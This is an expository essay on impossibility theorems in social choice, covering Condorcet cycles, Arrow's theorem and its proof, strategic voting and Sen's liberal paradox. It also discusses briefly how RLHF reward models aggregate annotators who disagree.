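# Impossibility theorems in social choice, population ethics and algorithmic fairness: a comparison

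## What an impossibility theorem says, and the concepts it uses

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a given kind meets every condition on a list. The object might be a voting rule, a ranking of possible populations, or a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The best known is Arrow's theorem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's views into one decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options satisfies five mild-looking conditions. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, from the same field, shows that a person's right to decide private matters can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. In population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist, philosophers and economists have proved that several strong intuitions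 about the value of lives conflict. In algorithmic fairness, researchers have proved that a risk score cannot, outside special cases, treat two groups equally by every natural measure.

One response to each theorem is to look for an escape, which is a change to its assumptions or conditions that lets the rest hold together. Social choice theorists have been looking for escapes the longest. Whether their findings carry over to population ethics and algorithmic fairness matters to anyone who has to combine conflicting demands into one objective, including developers of AI systems.

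### The Condorcet cycle

The oldest example of the trouble needs only three voters and three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each row is an ordering, which is a ranking that compares every pair of options and is transitive. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Ties are allowed, so "A first, B and C tied" is also an ordering. The three rows together make up a profile, which is a complete list of inputs, usually one ranking per person. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective ranking or choice. For example, pairwise majority voting ranks x above y when more voters prefer x to y than the reverse, and dictatorship copies the ranking of one fixed voter.

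Now apply pairwise majority voting to the table:

- A against B: voters 1 and 3 prefer A, voter 2 prefers B. A wins by 2 to 1.
- B against C: voters 1 and 2 prefer B, voter 3 prefers C. B wins by 2 to 1.
- C against A: voters 2 and 3 prefer C, voter 1 prefers A. C wins by 2 to 1.

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although every voter is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, and it leaves the group with no best option, since each one loses to another. A knockout contest produces a winner, but the cycle remains. If A meets B first, A wins that round and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda picks the result. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow suggested disarmament, cold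 war and hot war as the three options, and thought that recent votes in the US Congress on federal aid to schools had shown the pattern in a pure form.

### From a failed rule to a proof

The cycle shows only that one particular rule sometimes fails to return an ordering. Other rules do return one for the same profile. The Borda count, for example, gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, so A, B and C receive six points each. This three-way tie is an ordering, though it gives the voters little help in choosing.

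The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that Condorcet, Borda and their nineteenth- and twentieth-century successors studied the properties of particular voting procedures. Arrow instead began with the properties and asked which procedures have them. He set out to show that "these difficulties are general".

Trying out rules one by one could not have settled that, because there are too many of them. Mathematically, an aggregation rule is a table with one row for each possible profile and one collective result in each row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the arithmetic. Two voters who each back one of two options can produce four profiles, and each row has three possible results (one option, the other, or a tie), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. A person could check all 81, and a complete check would be a proof.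 With three voters and three options, each voter has 13 possible orderings, counting ties. That makes 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles and 13 to the power 2,197 ways to fill in the table with orderings, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Someone who had found a fault in each of a million rules would have learned almost nothing about the rest.

The usual proof is by contradiction. One assumes that some rule meets every condition, then derives two statements that cannot both be true, for instance that one option ranks below another and also at least as high. Because the proof uses only the conditions, it covers every possible rule, including those nobody has thought of yet. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that their fairness theorem likewise holds however the score is produced, whether by an algorithm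 or by human judgment. A better algorithm therefore does not avoid the theorem unless it predicts perfectly.

In population ethics, the two stages, failed search and then proof, came within about a decade of each other. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) reviews three attempts by economists and philosophers to rank populations in a way that fits common intuitions. Each attempt avoided the problem that had prompted it but had a different one. Theodore Sider, who made one of the attempts, conjectured in 1991 that a satisfactory theory was perhaps "just around the bend". That was a reasonable hope after only a few failures. Arrhenius then proved that no theory of the kind Sider was looking for meets every condition on a short list, so anyone still hoping for one had to dispute at least one of the conditions.

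A reader can always dispute any single condition, because the conditions conflict only when taken together. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) gives, for each of its five conditions, a principle that violates only that condition. Even the principle that all possible populations are equally good violates only one of the five. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of an ordering. If any one condition is dropped from such a list, the others become compatible, though sometimes only in a rule that nobody would want.

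Mathematics cannot settle which condition to reject, and a person who rejects one makes no logical error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments, although writers often call them axioms, which suggests the near-certain truths of logic or geometry.

It also matters how often a rule has to fail. Arrow proved that any aggregation rule that meets the other conditions fails on at least one profile, but a given electorate might never produce that profile. Arrow himself noted that the voting paradox need not occur. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because every risk score violates at least one of their conditions in every population except two special kinds. Ruling out awkward inputs therefore has very different prospects as a remedy in the two cases.

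Sen (1999) argues in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that the large number of impossibility theorems does not make social choice hopeless. Many rules satisfy a short list of conditions. A theorist who wants to single out one rule adds conditions until no others are left, and any further condition that this rule fails will then leave none. For example, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the two options alike, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction. No rule meets all these conditions and also keeps the status quo unless two thirds of voters oppose it. For Sen, the main question is how reasonable the conditions are.

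### Welfare, populations and risk scores

Arrow's rules take only orderings as input. An ordering records that someone prefers A to B, but not by how much. Utilities can record this, because a utility is a number for how well off a person is or how strongly they want something. Adding up utilities, or weighing one person's gain against another's loss, also requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's levels or gains can be measured against another's. Like most economists of the 1940s, Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. Sen gave the emperor Nero as a counterexample. Most people would readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if they could not put an exact figure on anyone's feelings.

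Population ethics assumes that welfare can be compared between people, and it also has to compare outcomes in which different people exist. A population axiology is a ranking of populations by goodness, where the populations may differ in both size and welfare. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Ten people at welfare level 8 have a total of 80 and an average of 8, while a hundred people at level 1 have a total of 100 and an average of 1. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the larger population higher, and average utilitarianism ranks the smaller one higher. The two theories always give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed, as it usually is in ordinary welfare economics, so the problem rarely arises there.

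In algorithmic fairness, the inputs are facts about individuals instead of their preferences. A risk score estimates the chance that a person has, or will have, some property, such as a disease, an interest in a product or a new arrest. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The base rate is the share of a group that has the property. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored in 2013 and 2014. In those data, the base rate of reoffending over two years was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The fairness theorems depend on such a gap, which the designer of a score cannot directly control.

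### Chronology

Condorcet published his work on majority decisions in 1785. Arrow's article came out in 1950 and his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951; Sen's paradox followed in 1970. By then American researchers were arguing about educational and employment tests, which had come under scrutiny after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), these researchers proposed a series of mathematical definitions of a fair test between 1966 and 1976, several of them identical to definitions now used in machine learning. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that two of the leading definitions conflict outside special cases. The work largely stopped after 1976. The researchers had not agreed on which definition to use, and some had concluded that the choice depended on values that statistics could not supply.

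Derek Parfit described an informal paradox about populations in 1984, and others later formalised it. In papers from 1999 and 2000 and a doctoral thesis from 2000, Arrhenius proved theorems that do not rely on its most disputed premise. The risk-score theorems appeared after the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues released theirs in September 2016, and the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* followed in October, with a revision in early 2017.

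### Reward models

Developers of language models face an aggregation problem when they train on human judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and choose the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response a number. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))), which depends only on the difference r(y) - r(z). If the difference is 0, the formula predicts an even split. If it is 1, the formula predicts that about 73% of annotators will choose y, and if it is 2, about 88%. The developers adjust r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the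 formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high reward, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version.

If annotators differ only through carelessness, fitting the reward model is ordinary statistical estimation, and more data will improve it. If they disagree about what a good response is, fitting the model amounts to choosing an aggregation rule, as Halpern and colleagues argue. Suppose annotators divide equally into three camps with the rankings of the three voters above, and each pair of responses comes up equally often. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model gives each response a number, so it always yields an ordering, but no three numbers can reproduce these majorities, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). The best fit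 gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

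## Arrow's theorem and the limits of voting rules

Giving every option the same score, as the best-fitting reward model does for three evenly divided camps, looks like a safe response to a Condorcet cycle. Arrow's theorem shows that a rule can respond in this way only by giving something up elsewhere. With at least three options and at least two voters (but not infinitely many), no aggregation rule meets all of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their now standard form:

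- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering.
- Unanimity, also called weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. If every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.
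- Non-dictatorship: no voter is a dictator. A dictator is one fixed person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair and in every profile, whatever anyone else wants.

With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. Arrow required unrestricted domain because people choose a voting rule before they know what the voters will want. The condition is less compelling where preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on one scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite point. Arrow first defended social ordering by saying that a collective ranking should reflect rational choice. After James Buchanan objected that a group need not choose as an individual does, Arrow argued instead that a group's final choice should not depend on the path it takes to get there.

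### Why the rule cannot declare a tie

A short argument in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows how the conditions interact. Suppose some voters prefer x to y, the rest prefer y to x, and the rule declares x and y tied. We then place a third option, z, on the ballots in two different ways.

| | Voters who prefer x to y | Voters who prefer y to x |
|---|---|---|
| First placing | x, z, y | z, y, x |
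| Second placing | x, y, z | y, z, x |

Every voter still ranks x against y as before, so by IIA x and y remain tied in both rows. In the first row everyone prefers z to y, so unanimity puts z above y and therefore above x, which is tied with y. In the second row everyone prefers y to z, so z comes below y and therefore below x. But each voter ranks x against z the same way in both rows, so IIA requires the same result in both. A rule that meets the other conditions can therefore never produce a tie between two options when no voter is indifferent between them. If there are only two voters and they disagree about x and y, the rule has to rank x and y as one of them does.

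### The proof by decisive groups

The full proof extends this to any finite number of voters. A group is decisive over x against y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other voters think. A group that is decisive over every pair, in both directions, is called decisive. The proof begins with the group of all voters and shrinks it to one person. This version is Sen's, and *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* outlines it in three steps.

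Step 1 shows that a group's power over one pair of alternatives extends to every pair. Suppose the rule ranks x above y whenever all members of a group G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Consider a profile in which the members of G rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else puts y first and ranks x and z in any way. By unrestricted domain, the rule produces an ordering for this profile. That ordering has x above y, by the assumption about G, and y above z, by unanimity. Since it is transitive, x is also above z. By IIA, the same holds in every other profile with the same individual preferences between x and z. Since the voters outside G could have ranked x and z in any way, G is decisive over x against z.

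A similar profile shows that G is decisive over z against y. The members of G rank z, x, y, and everyone else puts x last. Unanimity puts z above x, and G's decisiveness over x against y puts x above y, so z is above y. Each of these steps replaces one option in the pair with a new one, and repeating them shows that G is decisive over every pair, including y against x.

Step 2 splits the group. Suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it in any way into two smaller groups, G1 and G2, and consider this profile:

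| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | y | z |
| G2 | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's profile with groups in place of single voters. All members of G prefer y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. Because it is an ordering, it also compares x with z, which leaves two cases:

- If x is above z, then G1 has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. By IIA it does so in every profile with the same split, and by step 1 it is decisive.
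- If z is at least as high as x, then y, which is above z, is also above x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so by the same reasoning G2 is decisive.

Step 3 repeats the split. The group of all voters is decisive by unanimity, so it contains a smaller decisive group, which can be split in the same way. With 100 voters, at most 99 splits leave a single decisive voter. That voter is a dictator, which contradicts non-dictatorship. The theorem assumes a finite number of voters because the splitting might never end with infinitely many.

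Step 2 of the proof fails for pairwise majority voting among three people, where any two voters are decisive together. Splitting such a pair gives y beating z and z beating x, which would imply that y beats x if the group's ranking were transitive. But under majority voting x beats y, so the ranking is a cycle and no single voter becomes decisive.

Weakening unanimity does little to avoid Arrow's result. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) cites a result by Murakami and Wilson that replaces unanimity with the weaker assumption that any option can end up above any other in the collective ranking under some profile. The rule must then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always reverses. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) traces the theorem to a tension between IIA and transitivity.

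### How the Borda score violates IIA

Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that nearly every voting rule in use satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and non-dictatorship, but very few satisfy IIA. The Borda count is a simple example of a rule that fails it. Giving first, second and third places 2, 1 and 0 points instead of 3, 2 and 1 makes the numbers smaller and lowers every total by the same amount. Three voters rank x, y, z throughout, and two others change their ballots.

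| Ballots of the other two voters | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, z, x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| y, x, z | 8 | 7 | 0 |

At first y wins by 7 points to 6. When the two voters move z below x, x wins by 8 to 7, even though every voter still ranks x and y in the same order. Three prefer x and two prefer y, as before.

### Strategic voting

Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings, but a group often needs only a winner, as Demuynck (2026) notes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem showing that the conflict remains even when a voting rule only has to pick a winner.

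Their theorem is about strategic voting, which *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) defines as getting an outcome one prefers by misrepresenting one's preferences. The theorem applies to any rule that selects exactly one winner from every profile, without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Any such rule either has a dictator, whose favorite among the possible winners always wins, or has some profile in which a voter gains by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard derived this from a more general theorem about games, which also covers ballots that are not rankings.

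The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such a voter under the Borda count. Voter 1 ranks A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 both rank B, A, C, D. An option gets one point for each option ranked below it, so B beats A by 8 points to 7. If voter 1 submits A, C, D, B instead, B falls to 6 points and A wins. Voter 1 ranks A above B on both ballots, so the Borda count also violates IIA here. Borda is said to have replied to such complaints that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa had proposed similar methods centuries earlier and recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

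The link between manipulation and IIA is general. Any rule that no voter can manipulate can be used to build a ranking. To compare two possible winners, x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. (Such a rule provably never picks a third option here.) Suppose the winner could change from x to y when voters reordered only the options lower down. If the ballots changed one at a time, some single voter's change would switch the winner from x to y. If that voter prefers x to y, they would do better to submit the old ballot when the new one is their honest view. If they prefer y to x, they would do better to submit the new ballot when the old one is their honest view. Either way the voter could manipulate the rule, which contradicts the assumption, so the ranking must satisfy IIA.

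So under a rule that nobody can manipulate, the comparison of x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y, which is what IIA requires. The ranking built this way also meets unrestricted domain, social ordering and unanimity. Arrow's theorem then implies that it has a dictator, and the same person dictates the winner under the original rule.

Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy IIA because giving it up brings "gross manipulability". This was not Arrow's argument, and it applies only where the inputs come from people who can misreport them and who care about the result. It also overstates what IIA can achieve, since every rule without a dictator can be manipulated once three options can win. In practice, people can only choose rules that are harder to manipulate.

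### Is IIA a demand of fairness or a limit on information?

The main argument that fairness requires IIA is about spoilers, losing candidates who change the winner by splitting the vote. Maskin gives an example modeled on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, as in many of those primaries, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Kasich to first place and Rubio to last, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter would have changed the order of Kasich and Trump, so under IIA the collective ranking of the two would also stay the same.

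Arrow's own arguments for IIA were weaker. He imagined a candidate dying after the vote, and said that the choice among the survivors should not depend on preferences about the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in this story the available options change while the voters' preferences presumably stay the same. IIA is about changes in preferences when the options stay the same. Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The American election of 2000 illustrates Gerry Mackie's criticism of IIA. IIA excludes voters' views on Abraham Lincoln from the comparison of Bush with Gore, which seems right. But it also excludes their views on Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and preferences about him were as observable as any others.

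Maskin accepts the argument from spoilers but thinks that IIA is stronger than it needs to be, because it rules out using evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose we know that a voter's utilities for three options are 10, 6 and 0, but not which option has which utility. If the voter ranks them y, z, x, the gap between y and x is 10. If the voter ranks them y, x, z, the gap is 4. Ranking a third option between two others therefore suggests a stronger preference between those two. Maskin proves that this holds on average for any probability distribution of utilities that treats the options symmetrically. In the five-voter example, the two voters' first ballots are thus evidence that they care more about beating x.

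Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective ranking of x and y must stay the same only if each voter keeps both their order and the number of options between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain and some mild conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences should not have too large an effect.

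Maskin also holds that the weaker condition still rules out spoilers, but this depends on defining a spoiler as an option that takes first-place votes from another. In the five-voter example, z takes none but still changes the winner. Without z, x would beat y by three votes to two, but when z stands, y wins by 7 points to 6. Supporters of y would therefore have a reason to nominate z. If they chose z because it resembles y, Maskin's assumption that the options are symmetrical would no longer hold. The same ballots can result from either a strong dislike of x or a well-chosen extra candidate, and a rule that uses only the rankings cannot distinguish the two cases.

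Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on an economics blog, points out that a rule based on pairwise votes cannot distinguish rational voters from irrational ones. Condorcet's three voters are each consistent, but the same three majorities would result from two irrational voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third with the reverse preferences. Perhaps a cycle should therefore be less surprising, since the count ignores the consistency of each voter.

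Holliday and Kelley defend part of the idea behind IIA without relying on strength of preference. In their view, the advantage of A over B should depend only on how voters rank A against B, as IIA suggests, but the standard that this advantage has to meet may depend on the rest of the profile. They compare two profiles of three voters. In the first, two voters rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C. The second is Condorcet's profile. A beats B by 2 to 1 in both. Ranking A above B is reasonable in the first profile, but in the second the three options have symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and avoids cycles cannot rank A above B. Anyone who accepts both judgments has to reject IIA.

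Fairness can require information that IIA excludes. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. A division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. If someone proposes moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann, Ann is in favor and Bob is against, whether the current division or the proposed one is free of envy. To find out which one is, a rule has to consult their preferences about a third option, in which they swap baskets, and IIA does not allow this. Fleurbaey's example and the two profiles above count against treating IIA as a general requirement of fairness, although vote splitting is a good reason to want some limit on how losing candidates affect the result.

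### "No fair voting system exists"

The dictator in Arrow's theorem is the same person in every profile, including all those in which everyone else wants the opposite. *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?* (Uhlmann 2023) mistakenly argues that the dictator could be someone whose preferences match the result by chance, and on that basis rejects the view, often drawn from the theorem, that no voting system can be fair. In a single election, one voter may well agree with the collective ranking on every pair without the result being undemocratic, but chance cannot explain why the same voter would match it in every profile.

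The better objection is that Arrow's conditions don't define fairness. The Borda count treats all voters alike and all options alike, respects unanimous preferences and always returns an ordering. It fails IIA, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that makes it unfair. Meeting a condition also isn't enough to make a rule fair. A rule that followed one person's ranking except when all the other voters agreed on the opposite would have no dictator, but few people would call it fair.

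The theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings alone. It does not cover rules in which voters grade each option, as Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview, or rules that compare one person's welfare with another's. Later quantitative versions address how often a rule must fail.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent idea. His conclusion follows only if the will of the people has to be an ordering that a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions could produce from voters' rankings. Sen (2014) takes nearly the opposite view, that the theorem and the research it inspired have made people much better at reasoning about collective decisions.

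## Sen's liberal paradox: personal rights against unanimous preference

Much of the argument about Arrow's theorem concerns IIA, so one might expect the trouble to end once IIA is gone. Sen's liberal paradox doesn't use it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain and unanimity, both as in Arrow's theorem.
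- Acyclicity: the collective ranking never contains a cycle of strict preferences, such as x above y, y above z and z above x.
- Minimal liberty (Sen's "minimal liberalism"): at least two people are each decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of options.

The last condition rests on the idea that some options differ only in a matter private to one person. If two outcomes differ only in the color of your walls, and you prefer pink to white, society should rank the outcome with pink walls higher, even if most of your neighbors prefer white.

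Acyclicity is weaker than the transitivity Arrow requires of a social ordering. A ranking that ties x with y and y with z but puts x above z is not transitive, yet it contains no cycle. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, restates Sen's result that a ranking that compares every pair has a best option in every finite set of options exactly when it is acyclic. Choosing by such a ranking therefore requires acyclicity but not transitivity.

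### Prude, Lewd and the book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude doesn't want to read the book, but minds even more the thought of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it, but would take more pleasure in Prude's discomfort. Now apply the conditions:

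- "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does. Lewd prefers to read, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
- "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does. Prude prefers not to read, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
- Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity it ranks higher.

These rankings form a cycle, and every option loses to another one.

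The same thing happens whichever pairs the two people control. If they control the same pair, they need only disagree about it. In the book example, the two pairs have one option in common. If they have none in common, let person 1 be decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w, and consider this profile:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | w | x | y | z |
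| Person 2 | y | z | w | x |

Everyone else may have any ranking with w above x and y above z. In the social ranking, person 1's right puts x above y, and person 2's right puts z above w. Unanimity puts y above z and w above x. So x is above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x.

Each version of the proof needs only one profile, so none relies on IIA, which compares results across profiles. Minimal liberty does include a limited form of IIA, because the rule ranks a protected pair using only one person's ordering of those two options. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, IIA and transitivity extend control from one pair to all pairs. Without those two conditions, control is limited to the protected pair, so a person can decide the color of their own walls without becoming a dictator.

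### Sen's case against unanimity

Sen concluded that unanimity is the condition to give up, at least in some cases, because it takes no account of why people want what they want. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells a comparison Sen used to show this. In two possible societies, one person has gained at another's expense, and each person's utility is the same in both. In the first, the government taxed the richer person to help the poorer one. In the second, it let the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Under a theory based only on utility, these societies are equally good. Unanimity is a mild form of such a theory, since it excludes all other information whenever everyone's preferences agree. Sen still thought that a community could not lightly reject what all its members prefer, and objected only to applying the condition regardless of context.

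The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of conflict. They argued that anyone who gives weight to fairness or rights, apart from their effects on utility, must sometimes favor a rule that leaves everyone worse off, and that this is a reason to give such principles no weight. Chang replies that their conclusion goes much further than the conflict requires. A theory that puts unanimity first can still use rights to settle every case where people's interests conflict, and it is consistent and never makes everyone worse off. In the book example, however, such a theory selects the outcome in which Prude reads a book that Prude has a right not to read.

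### Taking private matters off the agenda

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, thought that rights should not be part of a collective ranking. People first exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and the collective ranking then applies only to what is left to decide. In Sen's example, Prude declines the book, Lewd reads it, and nothing remains to be ranked. This avoids the cycle, but both of them would still prefer the outcome in which Prude reads the book, so Nozick's proposal gives up unanimity whenever it conflicts with a right.

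The cost is easier to see with a second copy of the book, so that each person can decide independently.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither reads | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Both read |
| Lewd | Both read | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Neither reads |

Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does. So only Lewd reads, although both would rather that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players' individual best moves lead to a result that both like less than another available one. Suzumura credits the observation to Ben Fine.

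Suzumura uses a profile of this form to show that weakening the conditions does not help much. Suppose a right protects a person's choice only when they would make it whatever the others did. Suppose also that unanimity allows an option to be chosen when everyone prefers another, as long as the preferred option is chosen too. The rights then rule out everything except "only Lewd reads". Everyone prefers "only Prude reads" to this, so the weakened unanimity condition requires that it be chosen too, but the rights exclude it.

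### Rights as permitted moves

Rights can also conflict with one another, without any help from unanimity. Suppose Ada and Ben live next door to each other, and each can paint their front wall white or pink. Ada wants the walls to match and Ben wants them to differ. If each is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own wall, we get the following:

- Ada's right puts "both white" above "Ada pink, Ben white".
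- Ben's right puts "Ada pink, Ben white" above "both pink".
- Ada's right puts "both pink" above "Ada white, Ben pink".
- Ben's right puts "Ada white, Ben pink" above "both white".

Gibbard proved in 1974 that rights this broad are inconsistent with unrestricted domain. Sen's theorem does not depend on this problem, because it holds even when each person is decisive over only one pair of outcomes. But the example raises doubt about whether having a right means being decisive over outcomes.

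The economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued against Sen's definition of a right in 1992. In their account, a right is a set of permitted moves in a game, and the outcome depends on everyone's moves. Ada's right is that she may paint her wall either color and nobody may stop her. Suppose she and Ben paint on the same weekend without consulting each other, and Ada ends up with white and Ben with pink. Ada would have preferred "both pink", which differs only in her own wall, so by Sen's condition the result fails to respect her right. Yet she painted her wall exactly as she chose. This criticism seems sound, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other writers who found Sen's definition inadequate.

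Describing rights in this way does much less to remove the conflict. With two copies of the book, Prude and Lewd each make a permitted move, nobody interferes, and they reach an outcome that both like less than another. Sen maintained that the problem survives under this description, and the prisoner's dilemma supports his claim. The cycle disappears only because rights are no longer used to rank outcomes.

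### Waiving and trading rights

People in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by making an agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Gibbard based a rule on a libertarian tradition in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. As Suzumura sets it out, a person gives up a right to replace y with x if other people's rights, or unanimous preferences, could then lead from x to another outcome that the person likes no better than y.

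In the original example with one copy, Prude has a right to replace "Prude reads it" with "nobody reads it". But Lewd could then use a right to replace "nobody reads it" with "Lewd reads it", which Prude likes least, so Prude waives his own right. Lewd has no such reason to waive. Nothing now beats "Prude reads it", so the cycle is broken. Gibbard proved that rights that can be waived in this way are compatible with unanimity in every profile.

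The result depends on how the waiver rule treats indifference. Jerry Kelly objected that people have no reason to waive a right if the worst that can happen is an outcome they like just as much as the one they started from. Under Kelly's revised rule, they waive a right only if they could end up strictly worse off. Suzumura proved that no aggregation rule with an unrestricted domain can respect these revised rights, even if it ignores unanimous preferences.

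Suppose Ada wants only for the walls to match, and Ben only for them to differ. If Ada uses her right to turn a mismatch into a match, Ben can turn it back, which leaves her no worse off. Under Gibbard's rule she waives her right, because she might gain nothing. Under Kelly's she keeps her right and Ben keeps his, so the four rankings form a cycle again. Gibbard's rule can't accommodate Kelly's revision, which is a serious weakness because the revision looks like common sense.

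Trading a right also differs from having a rule waive it for you. Gibbard's rule waives people's rights on the basis of their preferences, without requiring their agreement. If Prude and Lewd actually sign a contract, the case for letting them carry it out is much stronger. But someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd was not, which would intrude on the private lives their rights are meant to protect.

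### Discounting preferences about other people's lives

The conflict between Prude and Lewd arises because each cares more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such preferences external, unlike personal preferences about one's own life, and argued that a just society should not count them. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this view attractive by pointing out that if a large majority is prejudiced enough against a small minority, adding up everyone's preferences could favor removing the minority. R. M. Hare answered that real prejudices are never that intense. Chang points out that weaker prejudices could produce the same result if the majority were larger or the minority smaller.

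If we count only personal preferences, the best outcome in the book example is that Lewd reads and Prude does not. Both still prefer the outcome in which Prude reads, so this solution also violates unanimity as Sen defined it. The conflict disappears only if we also restrict unanimity to personal preferences.

It is also hard to decide which preferences to exclude. Dworkin would also have excluded personal preferences that rest on moral or political views. Chang objects that a planner who followed this advice would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and might try to make them recycle less. It seems better to count people's convictions about how to live their own lives, and to exclude only their wish to impose those convictions on others.

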